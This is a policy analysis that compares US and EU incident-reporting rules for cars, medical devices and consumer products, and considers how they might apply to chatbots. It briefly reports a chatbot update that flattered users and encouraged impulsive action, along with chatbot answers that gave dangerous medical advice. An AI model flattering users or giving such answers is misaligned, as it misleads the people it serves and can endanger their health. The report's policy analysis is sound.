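Early-warning data arrive too late and in too little detail to help much in supervising a new technology. NHTSA says it used to have few sources of prompt crash reports, and that these varied by manufacturer. In 2021 it therefore issued its Standing General Order, which requires named companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, or Level 2 systems, which steer, brake and accelerate but need the driver's full attention.

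A crash on a public road counts if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets these deadlines, which have applied since 16 June 2025:

| Result of the crash | Automated driving | Level 2 assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an airbag opening, or a vehicle hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | 5 days | 5 days |
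| A vehicle towed away | 5 days | No report |
| Only property damage, above $1,000 or in certain smaller crashes | 15th of the next month | No report |

Before the amendment, companies had one day to report the more serious crashes and had to send an update on the tenth day. Now they update a five-day report only if they learn something materially new.

The five days start when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not checked the facts. The start of this period is much harder to delay than a decision that a defect exists. The order applies to both manufacturers and operators, but one report is enough unless the other company knows something materially different.

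NHTSA publishes the reports. A company may ask it to withhold only the software version, whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for, and parts of the written account of the crash. These include some of the most useful information for working out what went wrong. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a fine of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

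### Cruise's missing 20 feet

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of GM. The Cruise car ran her over and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

The next morning, Cruise employees described the crash to NHTSA in a video call without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video, but the part with the dragging failed to play, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). Cruise sent NHTSA the video the same day, but its one-day report left out the dragging, as did its ten-day report on 11 October. It corrected the account on 3 November.

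Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million in September 2024 and a $500,000 criminal fine that November. Losing its licence probably cost it much more. After the crash, California's motor vehicle department revoked the licence and Cruise suspended driverless operations nationwide, according to Fortune (2024).

NHTSA could show that the report was false because the agency had the video. The equivalent for a chatbot is the conversation log, which a regulator would have to get from the company.

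Two of the crash reports, together with two public reports, also prompted NHTSA to open an investigation two weeks after the crash. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) records that Cruise then identified 2,759 reports about how its cars behaved around pedestrians or after collisions. Of these, 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian, but only five involved a collision with one. The order covers only crashes, so NHTSA would not otherwise have received reports of the near misses. A chatbot regulator could likewise ask a company to search its logs on the basis of a few serious incidents.

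NHTSA's *Consent Order* with Cruise required the company to report its mileage in each zip code. The Standing General Order doesn't require companies to report mileage, so its crash reports alone can't give a crash rate. Cruise also had to summarise every material software update that it expected to affect the driving. A similar requirement might suit chatbots, but relying on the company's expectations would be a weakness, because companies can misjudge an update's effects, as OpenAI did when it expected the flattering GPT-4o update to be fairly subtle.

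### Recalls by software update

Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 by updating their software so that they would stay still after a crash like this one. Such recalls are now common. In 2025, recalls that manufacturers fixed at least partly through over-the-air software updates covered 4.4 million vehicles, about 15% of all vehicles recalled that year, according to NHTSA.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, filed two recalls in November 2026, days after California barred its cars from freeways. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recalls covered its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that Waymo had already sent out an update for this problem.

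The other recall concerned cars driving into closed freeway lanes, which had happened 11 times, according to *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026). Waymo had no final fix yet, so it kept its cars off freeways. It said nobody had reported a collision or injury from the fault. The state laws on frontier AI would not require a chatbot developer with a comparable record to report anything.

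An earlier Waymo recall shows why a regulator should hear about a fault even after the company has fixed it. Some of Waymo's cars had driven past stopped school buses. The company said it had finished installing new software by 17 November 2025, and it filed a recall in December. In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after the repair date, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. More driving or closer attention might explain some of those incidents, but NHTSA could investigate because it had a description of the fault and a date for the repair.

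### What carries over to chatbots

Early-warning reporting would suit chatbots well. AI companies already receive complaints, thumbs-down ratings and legal claims, and they could send a regulator quarterly counts for each version of a chatbot without admitting a fault. But the rule that companies need search only the records they normally keep would be risky, because it could reward companies for keeping fewer records. A chatbot rule would have to list categories that every company must count, such as complaints about medical advice. The regulator would also need people to read the results. More than 90 people work in NHTSA's defects office, and even that office failed to act on the warning about the Cobalt.

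Recall notices would also suit chatbot updates. A notice could identify the faulty version, the dates it was in use, what the company changed and when it first learned of the problem. The company would still have to file if it withdrew the update. The weak point is again deciding whether a defect exists. OpenAI could have argued in April 2025 that flattery was annoying rather than unsafe, much as Hyundai argued about its engines.

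A chatbot is easier to repair than a car, because an update reaches every user at once. On average, manufacturers had fixed only about 73% of the vehicles in their 2024 recalls, partly because owners have to bring many of them in. A chatbot's users would still need a notice, because they may already have acted on a bad answer.

Chatbot users are harder to find than car owners. Carmakers can use state registration records, and NHTSA says recalls of child seats and tyres reach fewer people largely because owner records for those products are less complete. A chatbot company can write to its account holders, but it may have no address for people who used the chatbot without signing in or through another company's app.

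Affected chatbot conversations are also harder to count than recalled cars. GM could say that its recall covered 2,190,934 cars, and the law could set a fine for each one. A chatbot company would have to estimate the number of affected conversations from a sample of its logs.

Cars and chatbots differ most in what counts as a defect. GM's specification required a torque of at least 15 newton-centimetres to turn the switch, and an engineer could measure any switch against it. A chatbot can give different answers to the same question, so retraining may make a dangerous answer rarer without eliminating it. It would therefore mean little for a company to report only that it had fixed the fault. The company should have to disclose how often the failure occurred before and after the change.

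## How medical device makers report harm and malfunctions

A medical device maker must report as soon as it has reason to think its device may have seriously harmed a single patient, and sometimes when the device has harmed nobody, whereas a carmaker files a defect report when it decides that a product line is unsafe. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, receives more than two million device reports a year, according to its *MDR Data Files*. A similar rule for chatbots would cover many failures that the AI laws miss. However, device makers have often filed late or left out important details, and for years the FDA kept many reports from the public.

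### What manufacturers and hospitals must report

The main duty is in Part 803 of the FDA's regulations. Under the eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* (the eCFR is the government's online edition of federal regulations), a manufacturer has 30 calendar days to report information from any source that reasonably suggests its device:

- may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or
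- malfunctioned, and the same fault would be likely to play a part in killing or seriously injuring someone if it happened again.

A serious injury is one that threatens life, causes permanent damage or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021) requires companies to report such an injury even if the device only "may have been a factor". The cause can be a breakdown, poor design, unclear labelling or an error by the nurse or patient using the device.

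The 30 days start when any employee receives the information, so the company can't gain time by putting off a decision, as Hyundai and GM did. The company must investigate the event, ask the hospital or patient for missing details and send whatever it learns later. The deadline falls to five working days if the company needs to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or if the FDA asks in writing for faster reports. A trend in the data can trigger the shorter deadline even if no single case would.

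A 30-day reporting deadline is long by international standards. According to *Global pharmacovigilance reporting*, the EU gives device makers two days to report a serious public health threat, 10 days to report a death or an unexpected serious decline in health, and 15 days to report other serious incidents. The EU AI Act uses the same three deadlines.

A manufacturer doesn't have to report an event if it has information that would lead someone with medical expertise to conclude that the device didn't cause or contribute to it. The manufacturer must keep that information, and FDA staff can inspect and copy the file. A chatbot rule would need to require the same kind of record, because without it an inspector couldn't tell whether a company had good grounds for not reporting.

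Hospitals, nursing homes and outpatient clinics must file their own reports. They have ten working days to report a death to both the FDA and the manufacturer. They have the same time to report a serious injury to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if they don't know who made the device. They don't have to report malfunctions that hurt nobody. Doctors' offices are exempt altogether, though anyone can file a voluntary report.

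### Malfunctions that hurt nobody

The malfunction rule requires manufacturers to report some near misses. Suppose an infusion pump, which delivers drugs into a vein, starts running too fast, and a nurse stops it before the patient gets an overdose. The manufacturer must report the fault if it would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone if it happened again. Manufacturers must assume that it will happen again, so they can't avoid reporting a fault by showing that it is rare. The FDA noted in 2024 that most of the reports it receives are about malfunctions.

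In the invented case of the woman whose chatbot wrongly told her she could take ibuprofen with her blood thinner, the usual definitions made whether it counted as an incident depend on what she did after the conversation, which the company couldn't see. Under the malfunction rule, it would depend on the answer itself. If a company sold the chatbot for checking drug interactions, the wrong answer would be a malfunction, even though the chatbot answered correctly the next day. The company would then have to consider what would probably happen if another user received the same wrong answer.

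A chatbot rule would have to define "likely" carefully. If only one user in 50 would follow the advice, the advice is unlikely to injure any particular user. But if the chatbot repeats it to 10,000 people, about 200 will follow it, and some of them may well bleed. For a product with one model and millions of users, it makes more sense to consider everyone who might receive the advice.

A malfunction also requires a standard that the product failed to meet. For a medical device, that standard includes every claim on its label. The developer of a general chatbot could say it never promised correct medical answers, so a rule could hold companies to their own written standards, such as those OpenAI used to grade its chatbot's answers about suicide.

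### Reporting without admitting fault

Companies would resist such a low threshold much more if reporting an event meant admitting responsibility for it. The regulations therefore provide that a report is "not necessarily an admission" that the device, the company or its employees caused or contributed to the event, and the company may expressly deny that they did.

This clause lets a manufacturer report an event without accepting blame for it. A similar clause for chatbots would have let OpenAI report that ChatGPT might have contributed to Adam Raine's death while disputing his parents' account in court.

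The clause offers limited protection. People can still sue, and the FDA can publish the report after removing trade secrets and personal information. The word "necessarily" also seems to leave room for a report to count as an admission, for instance if the company writes that a bug it already knew about killed the patient. A company's lawyers will still want to check every sentence, but the clause gives them less reason to advise against filing.

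### Reporting a fix

Part 806 of the eCFR, *Reports of corrections and removals*, requires a manufacturer that corrects or removes a device to reduce a risk to health to tell the FDA within ten working days of starting, unless it has already reported the action under Part 803. The manufacturer must describe what prompted the action, any known injuries and the number of devices involved, and attach copies of what it told customers. A non-admission clause also applies to these reports.

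The eCFR's *General Provisions* define a correction broadly enough to include a software update. A "risk to health" can be temporary or reversible, so a fix may be reportable even if the fault would never have caused a serious injury. A company must keep a record of a change that only improves performance, but doesn't have to report it. The FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)* calls a recall a "voluntary action", which is slightly misleading because a company must report a recall it starts to reduce a health risk.

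If ChatGPT had been a medical device, OpenAI might have had to report withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update, because responses that encourage users to act impulsively could put their health at risk.

### Why counts in MAUDE aren't rates

The FDA publishes device reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Manufacturers file more than 95% of these reports (Schneider, 2025, *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*). In March 2026 the FDA launched AEMS, a system that publishes reports in real time, and planned to replace MAUDE with it from May.

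The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns that the database's reports alone can't show how often an event happens or what caused it. Many events go unreported, some reports are wrong, and there may be no confirmation that the device caused the event. The database also doesn't record how often people use each device.

A device with fewer reports isn't necessarily safer, because it may have been used less. If one pump has 200 reports from a million uses in hospitals and another has 50 from only 10,000, the first has one report for every 5,000 uses and the second has one for every 200. Even these figures aren't rates of harm, because the second pump's manufacturer may be more conscientious about reporting. *Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters*, a study of devices for treating irregular heartbeats, does not compare the risks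 of different systems, partly for these reasons.

A chatbot company knows how many conversations its product has had, so a rule could require it to report that number with every count of failures. This would remove one of the main weaknesses of the device data, though the count would still miss failures that nobody notices.

### Late reports

The BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* describes a study, published in March 2025, of 4,432,548 reports that manufacturers sent to the FDA between September 2019 and December 2022. The researchers compared the date when each manufacturer said it had learned of the event with the date when the FDA received the report:

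| Time taken to report | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 days (on time) | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because dates were missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

BMJ Group states that over 1.2 million reports missed the deadline, but this total includes the 685,094 reports without usable dates, some of which may have been on time. About 600,000 reports, or 16% of those with usable dates, were definitely late. The late reports included reports of 1,004 deaths.

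Late reporting could be more common than the study found, because manufacturers supplied the dates and the study could only include reports that eventually arrived. Reports about high-risk devices were late more often than those about low-risk devices (22.4% versus 6.9%).

Most of the late reports came from three manufacturers and concerned 13 devices. The researchers recommended more active enforcement, according to MedTech Dive. The concentration suggests that action against a few companies could prevent many late reports. The chatbot market is also concentrated, so one company's late reports could leave a regulator unaware of failures affecting a large share of users.

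### Reports kept out of public view

From 1999 to April 2019, the FDA's alternative summary reporting programme let some manufacturers send quarterly spreadsheets in place of individual reports. Companies used it to report more than 480,000 injuries or malfunctions in 2017, according to KFF Health News' *Hidden Harm*. More than a million reports, covering about 15 years, were in a database that only the FDA could open, so a surgeon who searched MAUDE before choosing a device would not have found them.

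FDA spokeswoman Alison Hunt defended the programme as a more efficient way to review reports. That was a reasonable defence, because reviewers rarely learn much from repeated reports of a familiar fault. But summaries can be made public and still be efficient. The FDA ended the programme in 2019, citing public transparency, and has since published the old files.

*Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a BMJ study which found that the FDA had continued to allow summary reports through exemptions it never made public. The regulations let the FDA grant such exemptions in writing but don't require it to publish them. In 57% of the summary reports, the manufacturer described an adverse event without identifying any problem with the device or its use. In 11%, the manufacturer wrongly recorded several events as one, leaving nearly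 12,000 events uncounted.

A chatbot rule will almost certainly need summaries too. If a chatbot gives a billion answers a week and one in a million contains dangerous advice, that would generate 1,000 individual reports a week. One report per fault, with an estimate of how many conversations it affected, would be easier to read and probably more informative. The rule should require the regulator to publish those estimates and any exemptions it grants.

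### What reports reveal about AI-enabled devices

The FDA has authorised many devices that use AI, most for reading medical images. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found that researchers had tested only three of the 1,357 on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as deaths or hospital readmissions. Because there is so little evidence before a device goes on sale, regulators depend more on reports made afterwards.

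Public reports of problems with AI-enabled medical devices are sparse. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. They searched the FDA's MAUDE database and the safety notices of 18 European countries, and found nothing in either source for 826 of the devices. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices, including 22 with no report or notice. The search relied on matching names, so it may have missed some reports.

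The most common problems among the recalled devices involved how people used the device (12 devices), how the software ran (11) and what it produced (10). Ren and colleagues also conclude that devices with missing information about clinical studies were more likely to be recalled, but the evidence for this is weak. Their best estimate is a 39% higher hazard of recall, with a plausible range from 16% lower to more than three times as high.

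Earlier figures were even lower. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* counted 5.1 million MAUDE reports from 2015 to 2019, of which 215 concerned software that is a medical device in its own right. The number may be low because such software rarely harms anyone, or because people rarely realise when it does.

The medical device report form isn't much use for chatbots. According to the eCFR, it has fields for the date of manufacture, whether the device was for single use and what the manufacturer found when it examined a returned device. A chatbot can't be returned. A useful chatbot report would give the model version, the system prompt, the conversation and how often similar conversations had produced the same error.

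Manufacturers also choose from a list of standard problem codes. According to openFDA, the agency's public data service, reports from May to September 2026 used the code for incorrect or imprecise results 161,618 times and the one for a computer software problem 9,388 times. In another 14,605 cases, the manufacturer indicated that no code fit. Manufacturers could file an AI system's wrong answer under incorrect results, but it would be mixed in with faulty readings from ordinary instruments.

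An AI model can become less accurate because new cases no longer resemble those it learned from, a failure called concept drift. MAUDE has no code for it. A manufacturer can describe drift in its written account of the event, but researchers would have to search the text of millions of reports to find out how common it is. StarFish Medical, a device design consultancy, slightly overstates the problem when it says MAUDE has no way to report failures specific to AI, such as drift.

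### When a chatbot is a medical device

These duties apply only to medical devices, and whether a chatbot is one depends mainly on what the company intends it for. Federal law defines a device as a product intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, among other medical purposes. A chatbot sold as a treatment for depression would normally qualify, but one offered for general conversation normally would not, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms.

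Software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle is exempt from the device rules, and the FDA generally doesn't regulate low-risk wellness products. An app that helps people relax can therefore avoid the rules, but an app that claims to treat an anxiety disorder can't. If two chatbots gave the same dangerous answer, only the maker of the one with the medical claim would have to report it. This gives companies a reason to market a chatbot as a companion or wellness coach even if many people use it as a therapist.

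The FDA has moved slowly on mental health chatbots. In November 2025 its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, met to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI. The FDA had not authorised any such devices by then, and it doesn't have to follow the panel's advice. In the eCFR text of June 2026, the manufacturer's reporting duty has no special provision for AI, so a chatbot that counts as a device is subject to the same duty as a pacemaker.

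If a company sells a therapy chatbot built on another company's general model, the seller would normally count as the manufacturer and would have to report harm and malfunctions. The model's developer probably would not, although it may be the only one able to correct the fault.

### Harm that no hospital sees

The low causal threshold would work well for chatbots, because proving that a conversation caused a death is often impossible, while telling whether it may have contributed is usually much easier. Under the FDA's standard, OpenAI would have had to report Adam Raine's death within 30 days of learning that ChatGPT might have contributed to it. The state frontier laws would probably not cover his death.

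*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) presented adverse event reporting as a way to monitor AI after its release, and noted that existing regulators might already have the power to act on the reports. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues would at first require reports only of narrowly defined, severe events and leave lesser harms to voluntary reporting. They worry that a broader duty would overwhelm the system with poor data. The FDA's experience partly supports that worry, but a rule limited to severe harm would exclude the near misses that the malfunction rule collects. Compulsory summaries of dangerous malfunctions might avoid both problems.

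Relying on hospitals to report incidents, as the FDA does, would work badly for chatbots. When an infusion pump fails, the staff can see both the pump and the patient. If the woman in the earlier example had taken the ibuprofen and gone to an emergency department with a bleed, the doctor would probably have asked what she had taken but might not have asked who told her it was safe. The hospital would know about the bleed and the chatbot company would have a record of the conversation, but neither would have a reason to contact the other.

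Many health workers who see a device fail don't report it. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* combined surveys from many places and found that about 45% of health professionals had encountered an adverse event involving a device, while about 17% had ever reported one. The results varied widely between surveys, and the two figures come from partly different groups, so they don't give the share of events that go unreported.

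An editorial published with the 2025 BMJ study argued that regulators should rely less on people filing reports and should actively look for harm in routine health records. A chatbot company could similarly check a sample of its conversations regularly. That would uncover dangerous answers that nobody had complained about, but the company would still have to ask users or their families what happened next.

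## How consumer product makers report hazards

The Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 covers most household goods in the United States, from toys to treadmills. Companies that make or sell these goods have less time to report a hazard than makers of cars or medical devices, but the public usually learns of the report only if a recall follows. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which enforces the Act, has no clear authority over chatbots, partly because courts and legislatures haven't settled whether a chatbot is a product.

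### The duty to report

Section 15(b) of the Act requires a company to report when it has information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product:

- has a defect that could create a substantial risk of injury,
- creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death, or
- breaks a safety rule or ban that CPSC enforces.

A company may have to report a product defect even if nobody has been hurt. To decide whether a risk is substantial, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) considers how many defective products are on the market and how badly one could injure someone. A company that has sold millions of units may therefore have to report a defect that is unlikely to injure any particular owner.

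One reporting rule requires almost no judgement. A company must report any incident in which a child chokes on a small part of a toy and then dies, suffers serious injury, stops breathing for any length of time or needs medical treatment, even if the toy was not defective.

The company has 24 hours to report once it has reportable information. If it is unsure whether the information qualifies, it may investigate first, normally for no more than ten working days. After that, CPSC presumes that the company knows everything a diligent investigation would have uncovered. The regulations also allow about five working days for the information to reach the chief executive from an employee who should have recognised its importance. A company could therefore take about three weeks and still be on time, though CPSC advises companies to report when in doubt.

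The presumption would be very useful in a chatbot rule, because a company that received a worrying complaint would gain nothing by not searching its logs. It would be less useful against a company that received no complaints, because nothing would have prompted it to investigate.

Manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers all have to report hazards. A company is excused only if it actually knows that another has already given CPSC adequate information. CPSC's confidentiality rules generally prevent it from telling one company what another has reported, so companies have to ask each other. An equivalent rule for chatbots would require both the developer and the operator to report, unless one actually knew that the other had already filed an adequate report.

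Lawsuits can also trigger a report. Under section 37, a manufacturer must report when at least three suits over deaths or grievous injuries from the same product model end in settlements or wins for the plaintiffs within a set two-year period. This threshold is easy to check but gives poor early warning, because the suits have usually been running for years by the time it is met.

### The reward for a quick recall

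A company can choose CPSC's Fast Track programme when it files its report. It must be ready to stop selling the product and begin a recall within 20 working days. In return, CPSC staff don't make a preliminary finding that the product is defective and hazardous, which injured customers might otherwise quote in court. CPSC also suggests that removing a product quickly may reduce the number of lawsuits.

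The online system drafts the recall announcement, which the company reviews and approves before submitting its report, according to CPSC's *Fast Track Questions*. U.S. PIRG Education Fund's *Safe at Home* (2024) found that more than half of recalls in the period it covered took this route, but that some companies delayed for months or years.

It makes sense to reward companies for recalling treadmills quickly, because such recalls are slow and expensive, but chatbot companies would need a different incentive because they can withdraw a faulty update within days. A regulator could offer lighter treatment to chatbot companies that promptly disclose how many conversations a fault affected and when they first knew of it.

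### What CPSC may publish

Section 6(b) of the Act restricts what CPSC can tell the public about a named company. Before releasing information that identifies a manufacturer, CPSC must normally take reasonable steps to ensure the information is accurate and fair, and give the manufacturer 15 days to comment. The manufacturer can ask a court to block the release.

The restrictions on disclosing section 15(b) reports are tighter. CPSC can't disclose what a company has reported unless it has filed a legal complaint about the product, accepted a settlement that provides a remedy, published a finding that public health or safety requires disclosure, or obtained the company's consent. NHTSA, by contrast, publishes carmakers' defect reports.

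There are decent arguments for some confidentiality. CPSC wants companies to report before they are certain a product is dangerous, and many reports turn out to need no corrective action. Publishing all of them could damage firms that had done nothing wrong, and companies might start waiting for proof before they report. But a parent can unknowingly keep using a dangerous product while CPSC and the manufacturer negotiate over a recall.

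Since 2011, consumers and anyone else who knows of an injury, or a risk of one, have been able to report it through SaferProducts.gov, a public database that Congress largely exempted from section 6(b). CPSC aims to forward each eligible report to the manufacturer within five working days, and normally publishes it ten working days later, even if the company hasn't replied. In the meantime, the company can write a reply to appear beside the report, ask CPSC to withhold trade secrets, or object that the report is materially inaccurate.

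Companies sometimes fight these reports in court. In 2012 a manufacturer, suing under the name "Company Doe", persuaded a federal judge to keep a report about an infant's death out of the database, and the court sealed much of the case. Consumer groups objected to the sealing, and an appeals court ordered the case unsealed in 2014.

The database is also small. CPSC estimated that about 7,960 people and organisations would report harm each year, according to PolicyRisk's *CPSC Extends Database for Product Safety Info Collection* (2025). The FDA receives far more device reports, mostly because manufacturers have to file them.

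A similar database could work better for chatbots in one respect, because a user can attach the conversation, while a burnt toaster may provide little evidence of what went wrong. The company could then say in its reply how often similar answers appear in its logs.

### Gree's dehumidifiers and Peloton's treadmill

Gree, a Chinese appliance maker, sold dehumidifiers in the United States that could overheat and catch fire. According to federal prosecutors, people in the business knew about the problem in September 2012 but didn't report it for months. Gree recalled more than two million dehumidifiers in September 2013. In March 2016 it agreed to pay a civil penalty of $15.45 million, a record at the time.

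The criminal case took much longer. In October 2021 Gree's companies agreed to pay $91 million in penalties and compensate victims of the fires. The American subsidiary pleaded guilty to failing to report, while prosecutors deferred charges against two other Gree companies. This was the first corporate criminal case under the Act's reporting rules. In November 2023 a Los Angeles jury convicted two executives at Gree's American business of failing to report, and in June 2025 a judge sentenced them to 38 and 40 months in prison.

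The possibility of prison gives executives a personal reason to report hazards, whereas a company can treat a fine as a cost of business and pass it on to shareholders. Under car safety law, by contrast, late reporting is not itself a crime. Criminal cases over consumer products are slow and rare, however, and prosecutors must prove that the failure to report was deliberate. In October 2026, CPSC's acting chairman, Peter Feldman, gave a speech promoting criminal enforcement.

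Peloton disputed a warning about its Tread+ treadmill, which could pull people, pets and objects underneath. CPSC alleged that Peloton began receiving reports of this in December 2018 but did not notify the agency until March 2021. By then there had been more than 150 such incidents, including the death of a child and 13 injuries.

On 17 April 2021 the CPSC warned people with small children or pets to stop using a Peloton treadmill. Peloton called the warning inaccurate and misleading, then recalled about 125,000 treadmills on 5 May. Its chief executive admitted that the company had been wrong to resist. In January 2023 Peloton agreed to a civil penalty of $19.065 million, which also settled an allegation that it had distributed some of the treadmills after the recall.

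Peloton first responded by stressing how people used its product, as X did when it blamed users for Grok's sexualised images. In Peloton's case, however, the CPSC could investigate and issue its own warning, though only after dealing with section 6(b).

### Small penalties and a weakened agency

Since January 2022 the maximum civil penalty has been $120,000 per violation and $17.15 million for a related series of violations, according to CPSC's *Civil Penalties; Notice of Adjusted Maximum Amounts* (2021). The law requires CPSC to adjust these amounts every five years, with the next adjustment applying to violations after 1 January 2027. (The Consumer Federation of America (2026) gives the series maximum as $17.5 million, which is slightly too high.)

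The Act counts each product involved in a failure to report as a separate violation. At $120,000 each, a company reaches the series maximum of $17.15 million at its 143rd product, so the maximum penalty is the same whether an unreported defect affects 143 dehumidifiers or two million. That maximum is about 3.4% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue. It is much more than the state AI laws' $1 million for a first violation, but it would be trivial for the largest AI developers.

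Recent penalties have been close to the maximum. Mondaq's *CPSC Compliance* counts at least five penalties above $15 million since 2023 for failing to report immediately. In 2026 Clorox agreed to pay $14.15 million over bacteria in cleaning products, and Johnson Health Tech Trading agreed to pay $16.875 million over treadmills that had injured more than 70 people. Johnson's penalty was only $275,000 below the maximum for a series of violations, which suggests that the maximum now heavily influences the size of penalties.

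A bill described in Senator Peter Welch's *Consumer Advocacy and Protection (CAP) Act of 2026* (2026) would abolish the maximum penalty for a related series of violations and raise the basic penalty per violation from $100,000 to $250,000. Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky introduced a House version on 20 November 2026. The bill's sponsors are Democrats, but Feldman, now CPSC's acting chairman under President Trump, wrote in 2021 that the series maximum might leave the agency with "insufficient tools" against large online retailers.

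An uncapped penalty for chatbots would need a clear definition of a violation. If every affected conversation counted as a separate violation, a brief fault in a popular chatbot could in theory lead to a fine larger than the company's value, but the fine would be $250,000 if the whole model counted as one product.

Changes in CPSC's membership are another reason for caution. Trump fired three of its commissioners in May 2025, and a federal appeals court upheld the firings in September 2026. A judge closed the case on 30 November, citing that decision and a Supreme Court ruling that the president could fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, according to Bicycle Retailer and Industry News' *Fired CPSC commissioners' case officially closed by judge* (2026). CPSC did not regain a quorum, the minimum membership it needs to make formal decisions, until a new commissioner took office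 on 8 September 2026, according to its announcement, *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026).

CPSC describes its recent enforcement results as unprecedented, and in October it publicised praise from its inspector general for better management. But after more than a year of cuts, former employees fear that the agency is weaker than ever, according to Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken*. Both accounts could be right, because an agency with too few people to read incoming reports can still secure a few large penalties, and these penalties concern failures from earlier years.

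### The EU's stricter publicity

The EU's General Product Safety Regulation has applied since 13 December 2024. A manufacturer that believes its product is dangerous must immediately correct the problem, warn consumers and notify the authorities through an online portal. It must also report an accident in which its product caused a death or serious harm to health "without undue delay" after learning of it.

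The EU's General Product Safety Regulation favours publicity much more than section 6(b) of the US Consumer Product Safety Act does. Authorities share alerts about dangerous products, and the EU publishes them on its Safety Gate website. Companies must contact affected customers directly where they can. A recall notice can't use words that play down the danger, such as "voluntary" or "precautionary". Companies must generally let consumers choose between at least two of repair, replacement and refund.

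A rule on wording would be useful for chatbot companies, which can describe a dangerous fault as an improvement to the model's personality. However, the regulation covers "any item" for consumers, which includes a toy with a chatbot inside but may not include a chatbot on a website.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

Injured people have sued over chatbots under product liability law, so American courts have begun to consider whether a chatbot is a product. Under that law, a manufacturer can have to pay for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer took reasonable care, whereas a customer injured by a service usually has to prove negligence.

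The best-known ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The company argued that its app was a service (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026) and that its output was protected speech.

On 21 May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to continue. The judge accepted that the app was a product for Garcia's claims about its design, but not for her claims about ideas or expression within it, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. The judge also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

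The ruling was limited because the judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and other courts don't have to follow it. In July 2025, the judge refused to allow an early appeal, according to the National Law Review. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so an appeals court is unlikely to review the ruling.

Later cases haven't settled the matter. In February 2026 Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026) found that courts had not adopted a general theory of when an AI system is defective. The same month a California court agreed to handle 12 suits against OpenAI together, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). The court's name for the proceeding, "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", doesn't decide whether ChatGPT is a product.

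In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent over addictive features. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* cites the verdict in arguing that product liability should cover social media. The verdict supports this argument only indirectly, because negligence doesn't require a product.

AI companies still dispute that product liability law applies to chatbots. In May 2026, Google argued that a chatbot's changing outputs aren't suitable targets for product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). In suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University, described in Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, OpenAI told a Florida court that ChatGPT can't be considered a product.

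Google's argument isn't very convincing when the complaint is about design. A defective dehumidifier also catches fire only some of the times it is switched on, and a company can measure how often its chatbot gives a dangerous answer. The argument is stronger when the harm comes from what a particular answer says. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled that the publisher of a mushroom guide was not liable to two readers who needed liver transplants after relying on it, because product liability did not extend to the ideas in a book. The case of a chatbot that wrongly tells a woman she can take ibuprofen with her blood thinner looks fairly similar. Her lawyers would probably do better to challenge the company's decision to launch the chatbot without testing it on drug interactions.

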